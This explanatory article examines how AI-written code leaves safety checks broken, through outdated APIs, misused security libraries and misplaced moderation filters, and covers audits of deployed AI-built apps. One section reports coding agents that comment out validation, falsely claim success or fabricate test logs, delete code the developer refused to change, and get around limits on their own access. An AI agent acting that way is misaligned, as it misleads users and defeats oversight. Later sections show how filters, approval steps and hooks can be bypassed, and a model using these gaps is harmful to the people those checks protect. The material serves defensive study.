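Most of these measurements come from libraries for scientific computing and machine learning. The rates for moderation services or access control could be higher or lower.

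### Loud and silent changes

An agent can usually repair an outdated call that crashes the program on its first run. But if the call fails silently, the program keeps running with a check that no longer protects anyone. The same kind of API change can cause a crash or a silent failure, depending on how the library and the surrounding code handle it.

Removing a function is normally loud. The old call `openai.Moderation.create` raises an exception before the chatbot can answer, so the check fails closed.

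Renaming a parameter can be silent. Suppose a filter library once had a parameter called `threshold`, the score above which it blocks a message, and its maintainers renamed it `max_score`:

```python
def is_blocked(text, **options):
    limit = options.get("max_score", 0.8)
    return harm_score(text) > limit

is_blocked(message, threshold=0.2)
```

The two asterisks make the function accept any named option, including ones it never uses. The last line is meant to set a strict limit for a children's website, but the function ignores `threshold` and applies its default of 0.8, so a message that scores 0.5 gets through. If the function had listed its parameters, Python would have rejected the old name with an error. An invented parameter is likewise either ignored or rejected, depending on how the function is defined.

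A changed default leaves no trace in the code that calls the function. PyTorch has a real example:

```python
model = torch.load("downloaded_model.pt")
```

A file that `torch.load` reads can contain instructions that run when the file is loaded. Since PyTorch 2.6, `torch.load` by default accepts only the model's weights and a few harmless types of data. In earlier versions, the same call could run an attacker's code. A coding assistant trained on the new default may therefore write a call that is reasonable for version 2.6 but dangerous in a project that still uses 2.5. Training on more recent code would not prevent this mistake, because the assistant is already applying a default that is too new for the project.

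A changed response format can turn a check off or make it block everything. Suppose a classifier used to return "safe" or "unsafe", and a new version returns "safe" or "harmful":

```python
if classify(message) == "unsafe":
    return refusal
```

The comparison is now never true, so the chatbot answers every harmful message. If the programmer had written `!= "safe"`, the check would still work. If the new version had renamed "safe" instead, the chatbot would have refused every message with that check, and users would soon have complained. It is safer to test for the one value that permits the action than for a value that forbids it.

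Retiring a model name affects programs that nobody has touched. A team can keep an old version of a library, but it cannot keep an online service running after the provider switches it off. The client library usually raises an exception when the service rejects the name. A program that sends the web request itself may miss the rejection:

```python
reply = requests.post(URL, headers=HEADERS,
    json={"model": "retired-model", "input": text}).json()
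results = reply.get("results", [])
return any(result["flagged"] for result in results)
```

Once the provider retires the model that a safety check calls, the service replies with an error message that has no `results` field. The code substitutes an empty list, finds nothing flagged in it and treats the text as harmless. The check therefore stops working, even if it passed every test when the assistant wrote it.

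Models appear to be weakest on API changes that alter a function's behaviour but not its name or parameters. *RustEvo²* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned 588 API changes in Rust into tasks for ten models. The models solved 65.8% of the tasks involving newly stabilised functions, but only 38.0% of those involving this kind of behavioural change. Differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap. The result is still worrying for safety checks, because a compiler cannot catch such a change.

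### An encryption function that does not exist

A model can also invent an API. Deng and colleagues found a nonexistent encryption function, `crypto.createCipherGCM`, in a deployed application. The name is plausible because GCM is a widely used encryption mode that also detects tampering, and `crypto` is a real Node.js module. To use GCM, however, programmers call `createCipheriv` and include the mode in the algorithm name.

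In simplified form, such code might look like this:

```javascript
function protect(secret) {
  try {
    const cipher = crypto.createCipherGCM(key, nonce);
    return cipher.update(secret, "utf8", "hex") + cipher.final("hex");
  } catch (error) {
    console.warn("Encryption failed");
    return secret;
  }
}
```

`createCipherGCM` is `undefined` in the module, so JavaScript throws an error when the program tries to call it. The `catch` block then writes a warning and returns the secret unchanged, and the application stores it as if it were encrypted. If the function for reading secrets has a similar fallback, a test that saves a secret and reads it back will pass. A tester would have to look at what the application stored to notice the fault.

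Without the `try` block, the first attempt to save a secret would have failed visibly. Importing `createCipherGCM` by name at the top of a modern JavaScript module would have exposed the mistake even earlier, because the program would not have started in Node.js. In Rust, calling an unknown function causes a compile error. These early checks matter because *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) describes invented APIs as a failure specific to AI-written code.

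Testing removes most invented calls, but error handling hides a larger share of those that remain. Suppose assistants write 1,000 invented calls, of which 950 crash the program and 50 are inside error handling that hides the crash. If developers fix 99% of the visible failures and none of the hidden ones, about 60 invented calls remain, and the hidden ones have gone from 5% of the total to more than 80%.

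Some invented calls also go unnoticed because no test reaches them, for example in code that runs only when a user appeals against a ban. Without error handling, such a call would stop the program when somebody used that code, so a safety check containing it would usually fail closed. Error handlers that let the program continue are more dangerous because they can let an action proceed unchecked.

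Parris describes several related habits in AI-written code, including returning an optimistic value after a failure and continuing with reduced service without reporting it. This is often sensible for a feature like a weather forecast on a travel site, because the rest of the page is still useful without it. In a safety check, however, it hides API changes that would otherwise cause visible errors.

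A narrower handler avoids this problem:

```python
def is_harmful(text):
    try:
        verdict = client.moderations.create(
            model="omni-moderation-latest", input=text)
        return verdict.results[0].flagged
    except openai.APITimeoutError:
        return True
```

If the service takes too long, the chatbot refuses the message. A removed function, a retired model name or a misspelled field still raises an exception, so the fault is visible and no reply goes out.

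### Security APIs in Java

Besides calling outdated or invented APIs, a model writing security code can misuse an API that exists and is current. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2024) studied all three mistakes in GPT-4 in *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models*. They wrote 48 tasks involving encryption, secure connections, Google sign-in, fingerprint login and checks on the integrity of a phone or app. They requested 30 programs for each task, without mentioning security practices.

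The procedure yielded 1,057 valid programs, of which 946 used a suitable API. About 70% of those 946 misused it, including every one written for 23 of the tasks. Many had the encryption key written in the code. Others didn't specify an encryption mode, so Java used its default, which for the common AES cipher is ECB. ECB encrypts identical blocks of data identically, which reveals patterns in the original data.

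Most of the valid fingerprint programs used an API that Google had deprecated in 2018, even though GPT-4's training data ran to September 2021 and probably included the replacement. Most of the programs that checked a device's integrity used SafetyNet, a service that Google deprecated in 2023, after the training data ended. More recent training data would help with SafetyNet, but the fingerprint example shows that it may not be enough while old code remains common.

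The model also invented imports, including a class called `AndroidCheck`. Programs with these imports did not compile, so the misuse rate excludes them. It also excludes deprecated APIs, because Mousavi and colleagues counted those as a wrong choice of API.

GPT-4 misused Java's standard cryptography API in about 62% of programs. An earlier study of open-source Java projects found misuse in about 64% of uses. The similar rates are consistent with models copying public code, but do not prove it.

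*From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (2026) found a lower but still substantial rate of misuse in a newer model. Of 1,019 valid Java programs by GPT-5.5, 36.6% contained at least one detected misuse, compared with 58.5% for Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model. The tasks and detection methods differ from those of 2024, so the figures cannot measure the improvement precisely.

Every valid program that Llama wrote for hostname verification contained a misuse. This check confirms that a server's certificate belongs to the address the program wanted to reach. A well-known way to break it takes one line:

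```java
connection.setHostnameVerifier((hostname, session) -> true);
```

The verifier accepts every hostname, so an attacker who intercepts the connection can pose as a bank by presenting a valid certificate for another website. The code uses an API that exists and is not deprecated, so a tool that looks for outdated or invented names would not flag it.

### Changing what the model knows

The simplest repair is to correct the model's output without changing the model. Wang and colleagues' method, REPLACEAPI, uses a list of deprecated functions and their replacements. When one of these deprecated functions appears in the output, the tool deletes it and everything after it, inserts the replacement and has the model generate the rest. It fixed more than 85% of the deprecated calls generated by each open model in the study.

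Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, point out that the tool cannot search a completion until the model has finished writing it. Inserting a new API name also does not teach the model the new parameters, so it may continue with the old ones if they have changed.

Model editing instead adjusts the weights so that the model writes the replacement for an outdated API. Lin and colleagues compared ten editing methods on three small coding models. AdaLoRA was the best at producing replacements, but it also changed the models' answers to unrelated prompts, so the researchers developed AdaLoRA-L. This version estimates how much each layer of the network matters for different APIs, then skips the layers that matter for all of them and edits only those specific to the API in question. In their tests, this greatly reduced the changes to unrelated answers.

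Unlearning has a more modest aim, which is to make the model stop writing the deprecated call without prescribing what it should write instead. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, compared eight such methods. They used more than 7,000 cases in which one of three small models had actually produced a deprecated call. The method with the best balance, Gradient Difference, in effect trains the model to minimise

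*L*(code to keep) − *L*(deprecated code),

where *L* is the model's prediction error. Training therefore makes the deprecated code harder for the model to predict, while examples of its other code hold the rest of its behaviour in place.

The table gives averages for the three models on the cases used for training. The last column is the share of tasks solved on HumanEval, a general programming test.

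| Method | Wrote the deprecated call | Wrote its replacement | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 16.4% | 47.0% |
| Gradient Difference | 3.8% | 23.3% | 46.8% |
| AdaLoRA-L | 0.6% | 68.0% | 3.9% |
| Training on random labels | 0.2% | 0.1% | 6.3% |

AdaLoRA-L was by far the best at producing replacements, but it almost destroyed the models' ability to program. Liu and colleagues suspect that many edits, each pushing the model towards one fixed answer, do damage well beyond the APIs concerned. Gradient Difference removed most deprecated calls with almost no loss of general ability, and it worked nearly as well on code outside its training data.

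After Gradient Difference, however, roughly three quarters of the completions contained neither the old call nor its replacement. Liu and colleagues accept this because programmers can often continue code in several reasonable ways. This is less acceptable for a safety check, because a model that has unlearned an old moderation call might write the new one or might write no moderation call at all. The experiment did not test this, since it covered general Python libraries and mostly measured which calls appeared in the output.

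The method also worked less well on APIs deprecated after the model's training data ended, where developers would need it most. For StarCoder2, the deprecated call remained in 16.0% of completions for these APIs, compared with 3.5% for APIs deprecated earlier. For DeepSeek-Coder, the figures were 12.2% and 1.7%. These comparisons include only three late-deprecated APIs for StarCoder2 and seven for DeepSeek-Coder. The models tested had at most three billion parameters, likely far fewer than current assistants have. The method also requires access to a model's weights.

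REPLACEAPI and the editing and unlearning experiments all start from a list of deprecated names. Such a list does not cover the changed default of `torch.load`, whose name stayed the same, or the Java verifier that accepts every hostname.

*Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026) describes a method that can address misuse of a current API. The researchers built 48,000 pairs of programs, one secure and one insecure, that differ in a single cryptographic decision. They compared a model's internal activations on the two versions and extracted a common direction of change. Adding this direction to the activations while the model writes code raised the rate of secure choices by 5 to 15 percentage points across five models, without changing their weights. People still need to know which decisions are insecure so that they can provide a secure counterpart for each one.

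## Unenforced safeguards in deployed AI-built applications

A broken safety check in generated code does little harm if someone fixes it before the program goes online. Deng and colleagues audited 200 web applications that were already public, so their results show which flaws remain after release. The applications were written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Lovable, a website that turns plain-language descriptions into working applications. The audit confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 182 of the applications (91.0%) had at least one.

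### How the team found the vulnerabilities

Coding agents leave traces in the projects they work on, such as Claude Code's `.claude` folder or Lovable's name in a web page's metadata. The researchers searched GitHub for such traces and found 74,800 projects. They removed tutorials and projects that were very small, very large or barely documented, which left 38,078. They then kept only projects where an AI had made the first commit (a saved set of changes) and produced at least 90% of all commits and lines of code. That left 9,041 applications. The median application had 8,254 lines of code, and the median time from first to last commit was just over eight days, which leaves little time for a security review.

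About 96% of the collection were web applications, and 984 of those had a working public address. The team drew its 200 at random from the 984. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, running models from Anthropic and OpenAI respectively, each audited every application twice, with two different sets of security instructions. Their 800 reports listed 11,150 possible vulnerabilities, which the team reduced in three steps:

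1. The researchers merged duplicates and dropped flaws that an AI had not introduced, which left 2,125 candidates.
2. Another AI agent traced whether an outsider's input could reach the flawed code, and tried to build a harmless attack on the live application. This left 1,287.
3. Two researchers examined each remaining candidate independently and kept those that both judged exploitable. This left 1,186.

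False alarms should be rare after all this, but missed flaws are harder to rule out. Two outside experts audited 20 of the projects without seeing the agents' reports and found nothing new. Deng and colleagues therefore estimate a miss rate below 15%, using the rule of thumb that if something never happens in *n* trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*. The trials here were projects, so the limit applies to the share of projects in which such experts would find something new, not to the share of vulnerabilities that everyone missed. The agents also found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure practice application. Juice Shop is famous, so the models' training data probably described many of its flaws, which makes this result less impressive.

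The researchers rated 65.8% of the vulnerabilities critical or high in severity. The largest category was broken access control, in which a program lets people see or do things they have no right to. It accounted for 339 vulnerabilities and affected 64% of the applications.

### Eight ways the flaws arose

Two researchers read the code, surrounding comments and change history to explain each vulnerability, and identified eight failure modes. The last column of the table, which matches each failure mode to the conditions for a working check, is an interpretation and not part of the study.

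| Failure mode | Vulnerabilities | Critical or high | Condition that typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated security rules | 658 | 58% | The check exists |
| Demo-oriented design | 174 | 79% | The call does what its author assumed |
| Incomplete propagation | 110 | 66% | Execution reaches it on every route |
| Repairs that weaken a control | 100 | 77% | Depends on the repair |
| Steps left to the user | 72 | 67% | The check exists |
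| Forgotten obligations | 50 | 90% | The check exists |
| Fabricated assumptions | 13 | 62% | The call does what its author assumed |
| Insecure instructions | 9 | 100% | The call does what its author assumed |

The clearest example of incomplete propagation is an application in which the agent added a check for API keys. In shortened form:

```javascript
app.use("/api/v1", validateApiKey, v1Router);

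app.post("/extract-frames-scene", extractFrames);
app.post("/whisper-transcribe", transcribe);
```

The first line runs `validateApiKey` on any request to an address that starts with `/api/v1`, a new group of addresses that the agent added along with the check. Eleven older handlers, including the two shown here, have addresses outside this group, so anyone could use them without a key. Someone who tests the check by sending a request without a key to `/api/v1` will see it refused and may conclude that the application is safe.

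The same failure happens in reverse when an agent adds a route that skips a check the rest of the application already has, as the voice function does in the chatbot example. The total of 110 includes both kinds of failure. A more robust design would put `app.use(validateApiKey)` above all the routes, so every handler gets the check unless somebody deliberately exempts it.

One of the 50 forgotten obligations was a login without a password check. In simplified form:

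```javascript
app.post("/login", async (request, response) => {
  const typedPassword = request.body.password;
  const account = await findAccount(request.body.email);
  // TODO: check the password
  logIn(account, response);
});
```

Anyone who knows a user's email address can log in to the application as that user. The agent postponed the password check because the database had no field for passwords yet, and the application went online before anybody added one. The code reads the visitor's password but never uses it. An ordinary test that logs in with the correct password would pass.

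The application has a login page, but nobody wrote the code to compare passwords. If the check is the password comparison, it is missing. But users would reasonably take the login page as a whole for a safeguard, and in that sense the check is present but ineffective.

Demo-oriented design means that the agent built something to look finished rather than to be safe. One application stored tokens that gave access to users' accounts on another service:

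```javascript
securelyStoreTokens(sessionId, accessToken) {
  localStorage.setItem(sessionId, this.encrypt(accessToken));
}

encrypt(text) {
  return btoa(text);  // Base64, for demo
}
```

Base64 rewrites data using 64 common characters so that it can pass through systems that only handle text. Anyone can decode it without a key: `btoa("secret")` returns `c2VjcmV0`, and `atob("c2VjcmV0")` returns `secret`. Any script running on the page can read `localStorage`, so an attacker who gets a script onto the page can read the tokens stored there.

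The comment suggests that the weak encoding was a deliberate shortcut. The names `securelyStoreTokens` and `encrypt` are likely to mislead anyone who works on the code later. Not all 174 cases contain a fake safeguard like this. Some involve fixed demo keys, which are secrets stored in the wrong place.

The 100 repairs that weakened a control break different conditions. A second login route with fixed credentials leaves the real login intact but lets people bypass it, making it an unreached check. In other cases, agents loosened the check itself. For example, browsers stop a page on one website from reading another site's responses unless the second site allows it. During development, this rule often blocks a legitimate request and produces an error. Allowing every website clears the error, but the check then runs without blocking any site.

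The 13 fabricated assumptions concern a library, the structure of a database or the protection a technique provides. One involves the invented function `createCipherGCM`, and the error handling in that case also made the program fail open.

A coding agent that follows insecure instructions exactly can still produce a useless safeguard. One project's instruction file called for a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a few places along the alphabet, to protect an OpenAI access key in public code. The disguised key begins `ul-qtpl-`. Moving each letter back by one or two places gives `sk-proj-`, a common start for an OpenAI key, so a reader who recognises it can work out the rest. The researchers found only nine such cases, but they could identify a case only if the instruction was still in the project or a comment mentioned it.

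Most of the 72 steps left to the user are omissions outside the code. In one application, the agent wrote a backup function that saved the database to files, and the owner then published those files on GitHub. The files contained names, email addresses and hashed passwords.

Of the vulnerabilities, 658 (more than half) broke security rules that the user had not mentioned. Most of these appear to be missing checks. In one case, the agent inserted an external response into a web page without sanitizing it, which allowed cross-site scripting.

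### Why the audit gives no rate of ineffective checks

A safeguard was often present in some form in five of the groups: incomplete propagation, forgotten obligations, demo-oriented design, weakened controls and fabricated assumptions. Together they contain 447 vulnerabilities, or 38% of the total. Deng and colleagues classified flaws by how they arose and did not record whether a check was present, so this figure is not the share of ineffective checks.

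Some of the 447 involve no check at all, like the fixed demo keys. Meanwhile, the 658 violations of unstated rules probably include ineffective checks, because one of those rules is that the server must enforce security itself. Suppose a page contains this line:

```javascript
{user.isAdmin && <button onClick={deleteAccount}>Delete account</button>}
```

Ordinary users never see the button, but if the server does not repeat the check, anyone can send the deletion request without using the page. The check works for everybody who uses the application as intended but does not stop an attacker. A researcher could correctly classify this flaw as an unstated rule, but it is also an ineffective check.

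Which group a flaw falls into also depends on what the agent wrote in its comments. If the agent had left out the password comparison without a note, the researchers would probably have counted the same flaw as an unstated rule. The count of 50 forgotten obligations therefore depends as much on how often agents leave notes as on how often they postpone safeguards.

Even a perfect classification would only give the share of vulnerabilities that are ineffective checks. The share of all checks that are ineffective would still be unknown, because nobody counted the checks that worked. For example, an application with one unprotected route has one vulnerability whether its other 200 routes are protected or it has no other routes.

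### Incidents that users reported

An audit of finished code seldom shows what the agent told its user along the way. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) studies this through complaints, using 16,586 reports from the public issue trackers of 13 coding models and tools. Three language models voted on which reports described safety failures and shortlisted 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547. Many of these came from users of Claude Code. The paper counts any unintended harm during normal work as a safety failure, so the collection includes deleted files and unexpected cloud bills as well as security flaws.

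In 13 incidents, the agent dealt with an error or a failing test by hiding the problem, which Al Hasan and Biswas call evasive repair. One agent faced a type mismatch, meaning that a piece of data was of the wrong kind, such as text instead of a number. It commented out the validation code and left to-do notes in its place. The result of such a repair might look like this:

```python
def create_account(form):
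    # TODO: fix type error
    # require_minimum_age(form["age"])
    save(form)
```

Web forms deliver an age as text, so checking whether it is below a minimum number raises an error in Python. The right fix is to convert the text with `int(form["age"])`. Commenting out the call to `require_minimum_age` also removes the error, but then a nine-year-old can open an account. The function is still in the code and may still pass its own tests, although the program no longer calls it.

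False reports of success were more common. The researchers applied the label "deception" to 86 incidents in which an agent reported an action without evidence of having done it. They labelled 53 as fabrication, which also involves forged evidence such as an invented test log, and 50 as false assurance, in which an agent presents unsafe or untested work as sound. The labels describe the output, not the agent's intent, and one incident can have several. One agent described code as ready for production although it contained 16 serious SQL injection flaws. Another wrote that it had reversed an unauthorised change that was still in place.

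Such reports are especially harmful when they concern a safety check. People who do not read code can see whether a page loads, but they usually have to rely on the agent's claim that strangers cannot open their records. The study does not count how many of the false reports were about safety checks.

In one incident, a developer was building a safety filter to stop people from registering offensive usernames. The agent treated the filter's list of offensive words as harmful content. The developer refused the proposed change, but the agent deleted the code anyway.

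The study also reports 100 incidents of "authorization bypass", in which the agent got around limits on its own access, such as the folder it was supposed to stay in. These incidents are not evidence that the programs it wrote had broken access checks.

### The Lovable database flaw

The best-known example of unenforced safeguards in AI-built applications is a software vulnerability publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-48757. It concerns applications made with Lovable, which usually keep their data in Supabase, a hosted database service.

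In a traditional web application, the browser talks to a server, and the server decides what to fetch from the database. Lovable's applications often skip the server. As Palmer (2025), in *CVE-2025-48757*, explains, code in the visitor's browser queries the database directly with a key that anyone can find in the page. This is safe only if row-level security works. That feature of the database decides, for each row of a table, whether the person asking may read or change it. The developer sets the rules as policies:

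```sql
CREATE POLICY "own orders" ON orders FOR SELECT
  TO authenticated
  USING ((SELECT auth.uid()) = user_id);

CREATE POLICY "read orders" ON orders FOR SELECT
  USING (true);
```

The condition after `USING` must be true for a row to be visible. Under "own orders", logged-in customers see only rows that carry their own user number. Under "read orders", the condition is always true, so everyone sees every order. If a table has both policies, everyone still sees every order, because by default the database grants access when any policy allows it. A developer could therefore write a correct policy that gives no protection.

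Matt Palmer and Kody Low discovered the problem in March 2025. Both worked at Replit, a competitor of Lovable, so they had an interest in the result, but their method was simple enough for others to check. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes a script that opened the homepages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase, recorded their requests to outside services and changed each request to fetch all the data. It found 303 inadequately protected addresses across 170 projects (10.3%). The exposed data included phone numbers, payment details and access keys for other services. The script did not log in or look beyond the homepage, so the count probably misses some open tables.

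On Linkable, the site where Palmer first noticed the flaw, a repair left a way around the check. Two months later, row-level security appeared to work for logged-in users. But when Palmer removed the part of the request that identified the user, the database treated the request as anonymous and returned everything. It also accepted a new record marked as paid, although nobody had paid. Testing with two ordinary accounts would not have revealed either problem.

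In April 2025 Lovable introduced a security scan. According to Palmer, it tested whether a table had a policy, not whether the policy was right. A table with a `USING (true)` policy would therefore have passed, and its owner would have had more reason to trust it.

Lovable disputes the catalogue entry. NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025) records the company's objection that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the severity 9.3 out of 10 and still noted the dispute when the institute last updated it in April 2026. The objection concerns who is to blame and does not deny that strangers could read the data. It is a weak defence for a service that attracts people who cannot program, since they have no practical way to judge a database policy.

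In February 2026, the entrepreneur Taimur Khan found a reversed access check in an application hosted on Lovable. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports that it blocked logged-in users and gave anonymous visitors full access, exposing 18,697 user records. The check ran and examined the right thing, but the program acted on the result in reverse. Surprisingly, nobody had noticed, even though a reversed check turns away the people it should admit. SC Media's *Lovable platform faces scrutiny over app vulnerabilities and data leak* reports that the company still holds that users must deal with security problems before they publish.

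In a much larger survey, which appeared in November 2026, the security company Crissy Field worked with the newspaper Handelsblatt to find 159,041 Lovable projects in a web archive and examine the 34,545 that used Supabase. According to KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026), 24,664 of these (71%) sent database entries to a visitor who had not logged in. Not all of these are failures, because a shop, for example, has to show its products to everyone. The entries contained email addresses in 7,403 projects (21% of those examined), which is a better sign of a problem, though some of the addresses may be public contact details. One forum exposed more than 80,000 profiles.

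The 21% is not evidence that things have got worse since Palmer's 10.3%, because the two used different samples and methods. Palmer examined showcase projects of every kind and altered their requests, while Crissy Field looked only at projects with a Supabase database and recorded what they sent without being asked.

According to Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, Supabase has since changed its default so that, from 30 October 2026, new tables are closed to outside requests unless somebody opens them. Existing tables keep their old settings. If a developer forgets to set access on a new table, the application now visibly fails to load its data, which a coding agent can notice. The agent may then clear the error by opening the table to everyone.

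### Selection effects

All of these figures depend on which applications and incidents the researchers could see. The audit covers public GitHub projects whose owners had left the agents' traces in place. The 90% rule also excludes applications that people had substantially rewritten by hand. The 91% figure therefore applies to programs with very little human involvement, not to professional software that a team wrote with AI help. The choice of Claude Code and Lovable seems to matter less, because when Deng and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, vulnerabilities were about equally widespread and the ranking of causes was similar. Newer agents may do better, although some reintroduced the same flaws in a controlled replay of 70 of the vulnerabilities.

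Using AI auditors creates a subtler bias. Except in the 20 projects that outside experts reviewed, people judged only the candidates that an AI had flagged. An auditing model may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code. If both treat the same nonexistent function as real, for instance, the auditor will not report it, so the count of 13 fabricated assumptions could be too low. Using models from two companies reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the models were trained on much of the same public code.

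Testing on live applications also favours flaws that an outsider can trigger on demand. A check that fails open when a moderation service is down will appear to work if an auditor tests it while the service is running, and researchers cannot responsibly shut down somebody else's service to test this. Only 41 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities were in the category for mishandled errors, which may reflect the testing method as much as the code.

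Issue trackers have a stronger bias because they mostly record failures that users notice. People report a deleted database within minutes, but they are unlikely to report a safety check that silently stopped working. The 13 evasive repairs make up 2.4% of the 547 incidents, so this figure can't be used to estimate how often agents disable checks. Al Hasan and Biswas likewise caution that they studied only confirmed failures, so their counts can't be used to calculate a failure rate for any kind of task.

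Neither study compares AI-built applications with a matched group written by people. Deng and colleagues list figures from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that tracks common web vulnerabilities. OWASP found broken access control in 3.74% of the applications in its data, compared with 64% in the audit. The researchers warn against this comparison because the two datasets differ too much in scope and method. Four AI audits of an application's full source code, with attacks on the live site, would probably find more flaws than routine testing, whether people or AI wrote the application.

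Exposed databases are not unique to Lovable either. Abbi Labs, which sells security scans, cites a September 2026 study by the company UpGuard of about 300,000 websites that use Supabase, whether written by people or AI. UpGuard found 16,326 databases, about 5%, with tables that anyone could read. This is well below the figures for Lovable, but UpGuard only checked each site for a table named "users", so it would have missed open tables with other names. A fair comparison would require running the same audit on human-written applications of similar size and purpose, such as hobby projects from 2021, before coding agents were available.

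## Safety checks on AI systems: moderation, filters and human approval

An application built on a language model needs secure logins and databases like any other, but it also needs checks on what users send the model, what the model writes and, if the model is an agent, what it does. Coding assistants can write these checks, but nobody appears to have published a study of how often they get them right. The available evidence is indirect, consisting of the providers' documentation and sample code, which assistants are likely to follow, and experiments on related problems.

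### Checking what the model receives

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so a chatbot usually sends it the whole conversation each time. This function checks only the newest message:

```python
def answer(history, message):
    history.append({"role": "user", "content": message})
    if is_harmful(message):
        return "Sorry, I can't answer that."
    return generate_reply(history)
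```

A check on each new message can fail if the chatbot adds messages to its history before checking them. Suppose a user asks for a letter threatening to hurt a neighbour, and the chatbot refuses. If the user then writes "Please do what I asked", that message passes the check, but the model also receives the earlier request. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for Guardrails, a library of ready-made checks, warns developers about this mistake. They can avoid it by adding a message to the history only after it passes the check. A provider's built-in filter may also miss the earlier request. In ordinary chats, Microsoft's filter checks the latest user message for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm.

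Some filters also require developers to mark which part of the text came from the user. Amazon's Bedrock service has a filter for prompt attacks, which are messages that try to override the developer's instructions. According to AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, developers who call a model through `InvokeModel` must put special tags around the user's text. Without tags, the filter does not block prompt attacks. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* explains that Bedrock's other filters, however, examine the entire prompt if there are no tags. A developer who forgets the tags and tests the application with an insult will therefore see Bedrock block it, and may conclude that the protection against prompt attacks works too.

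### Checking what the user sees

Most chatbots stream their answers, which means that they display the words as the model produces them. This makes it easy to put the check in the wrong place:

```python
text = ""
for piece in stream_reply(history):
    show(piece)
    text += piece
if is_harmful(text):
    show("Sorry, I can't answer that.")
```

The user reads the harmful answer and then an apology. A test that only looks for the apology will pass.

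NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding checks to language models, uses a similar order by default. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, the toolkit checks a streamed answer in chunks of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. It sends each chunk to the user before checking it, unless the developer sets `stream_first` to false. A failed check ends the stream, but by then the user has already received the chunk, which could easily contain a leaked phone number. An official NVIDIA tutorial explicitly sets `stream_first: True` so that users see the first words sooner.

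Other providers chose the safer default. Bedrock holds back each part of an answer until the scan is complete, and AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* says developers have to turn on the faster mode. OpenAI's Guardrails library also finishes its checks before showing anything, unless the developer asks for streaming, which OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* labels "fast but less safe". An assistant that knows one of these products could easily assume the wrong default for another.

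Showing text before the check finishes can be reasonable if the check is meant to keep a chatbot polite, because cutting off a rude answer after a paragraph may be good enough. But the first paragraph may already cause harm if it contains private data or dangerous instructions.

### Checking what an agent does

An agent acts through tools, which are functions that the model can call. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, one example tool cancels a customer's order, and the agent has to pause until a person approves. Developers set this requirement separately for each tool. Suppose a coding assistant later adds a more general one. In simplified form:

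```javascript
const cancelOrder = tool({
  name: "cancel_order",
  needsApproval: true,
  execute: ({ id }) => orders.cancel(id),
});

const updateOrder = tool({
  name: "update_order",
  execute: ({ id, status }) => orders.setStatus(id, status),
});
```

The agent can now cancel an order without approval by setting its status to "cancelled". It needs no bad intent to do this, because both tools fit the task. The approval step still works when somebody tests `cancel_order`.

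Built-in tools can create the same gap. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents lets developers attach automatic checks to tool calls. According to the OpenAI documentation for the JavaScript version, these checks cover functions that the developer defined with `tool()`, but not the built-in tools for running shell commands, operating a computer or editing files. If a developer attaches a check to a `delete_file` tool but also gives the agent a shell, the agent can delete the same file with `rm` without triggering the check.

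OpenAI's toolkit can save time by checking the user's message while the agent runs. However, an agent that can send emails might send one before the check finishes. OpenAI recommends waiting for the check to finish when starting the agent sooner would be too costly or risky.

Claude Code users can write scripts called hooks that run at set moments, such as before a tool call. According to an older version of Anthropic's documentation, a hook blocks an action by exiting with code 2, and other error codes do not block it. But a Python script that crashes exits with code 1, and programmers commonly use 1 to signal any failure. A hook that detects a dangerous command and then calls `sys.exit(1)` therefore does not block the command.

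### Verdicts that only go into a log

Google's *Guardrails API* includes an official sample in the programming language Go. The sample sends a line from a cake recipe to Google's service to check whether it is dangerous, then logs the result for each policy. Every log entry begins with "Checks Guardrails violation", whether or not there was one. The sample does nothing else with the result, and its error branch contains only the comment "Handle error".

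This is fine for a demonstration, which has no answer to block. But if a coding assistant pastes the loop into a chatbot, the chatbot will give its owner a record of harmful messages without stopping any of them. The samples in OpenAI's moderation guide also print the verdict or the whole result without using it to withhold an answer.

Some products have a setting that logs what the filter detects without blocking it. Bedrock calls this "Detect (no action)", and Microsoft calls it annotating. It is useful during a trial, when a team wants to count false alarms before it starts turning users away. But the team may never switch to blocking, because the log fills with detected attacks and the filter appears to be working.

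Whether a verdict stops anything can also depend on the library. In OpenAI's Guardrails, a violation raises an exception by default, according to OpenAI's *Tripwires*, and the developer catches it and shows a refusal. Mend's *Enforcement* describes a very similar library that by default returns the verdict with the results and raises no exception. If an assistant writes the same `try` and `except` structure for Mend's library, the refusal never appears unless somebody has also set `suppress_enforcement=False`.

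### When the check cannot run

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models, filters prompts and answers automatically. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes without it. The response has the status code 200, which means success. The only sign of trouble is an error message inside a field called `content_filter_results`. This code misses it:

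```python
choice = response["choices"][0]
if choice["finish_reason"] == "content_filter":
    return "Sorry, I can't answer that."
return choice["text"]
```

When the filter works and removes an answer, `finish_reason` is "content_filter" and the user sees a refusal. When the filter is down, the field has an ordinary value such as "length", and the user sees the unfiltered text. Microsoft recommends looking for the error as well, which takes two more lines before the last one:

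```python
if "error" in choice.get("content_filter_results", {}):
    return "Sorry, please try again later."
```

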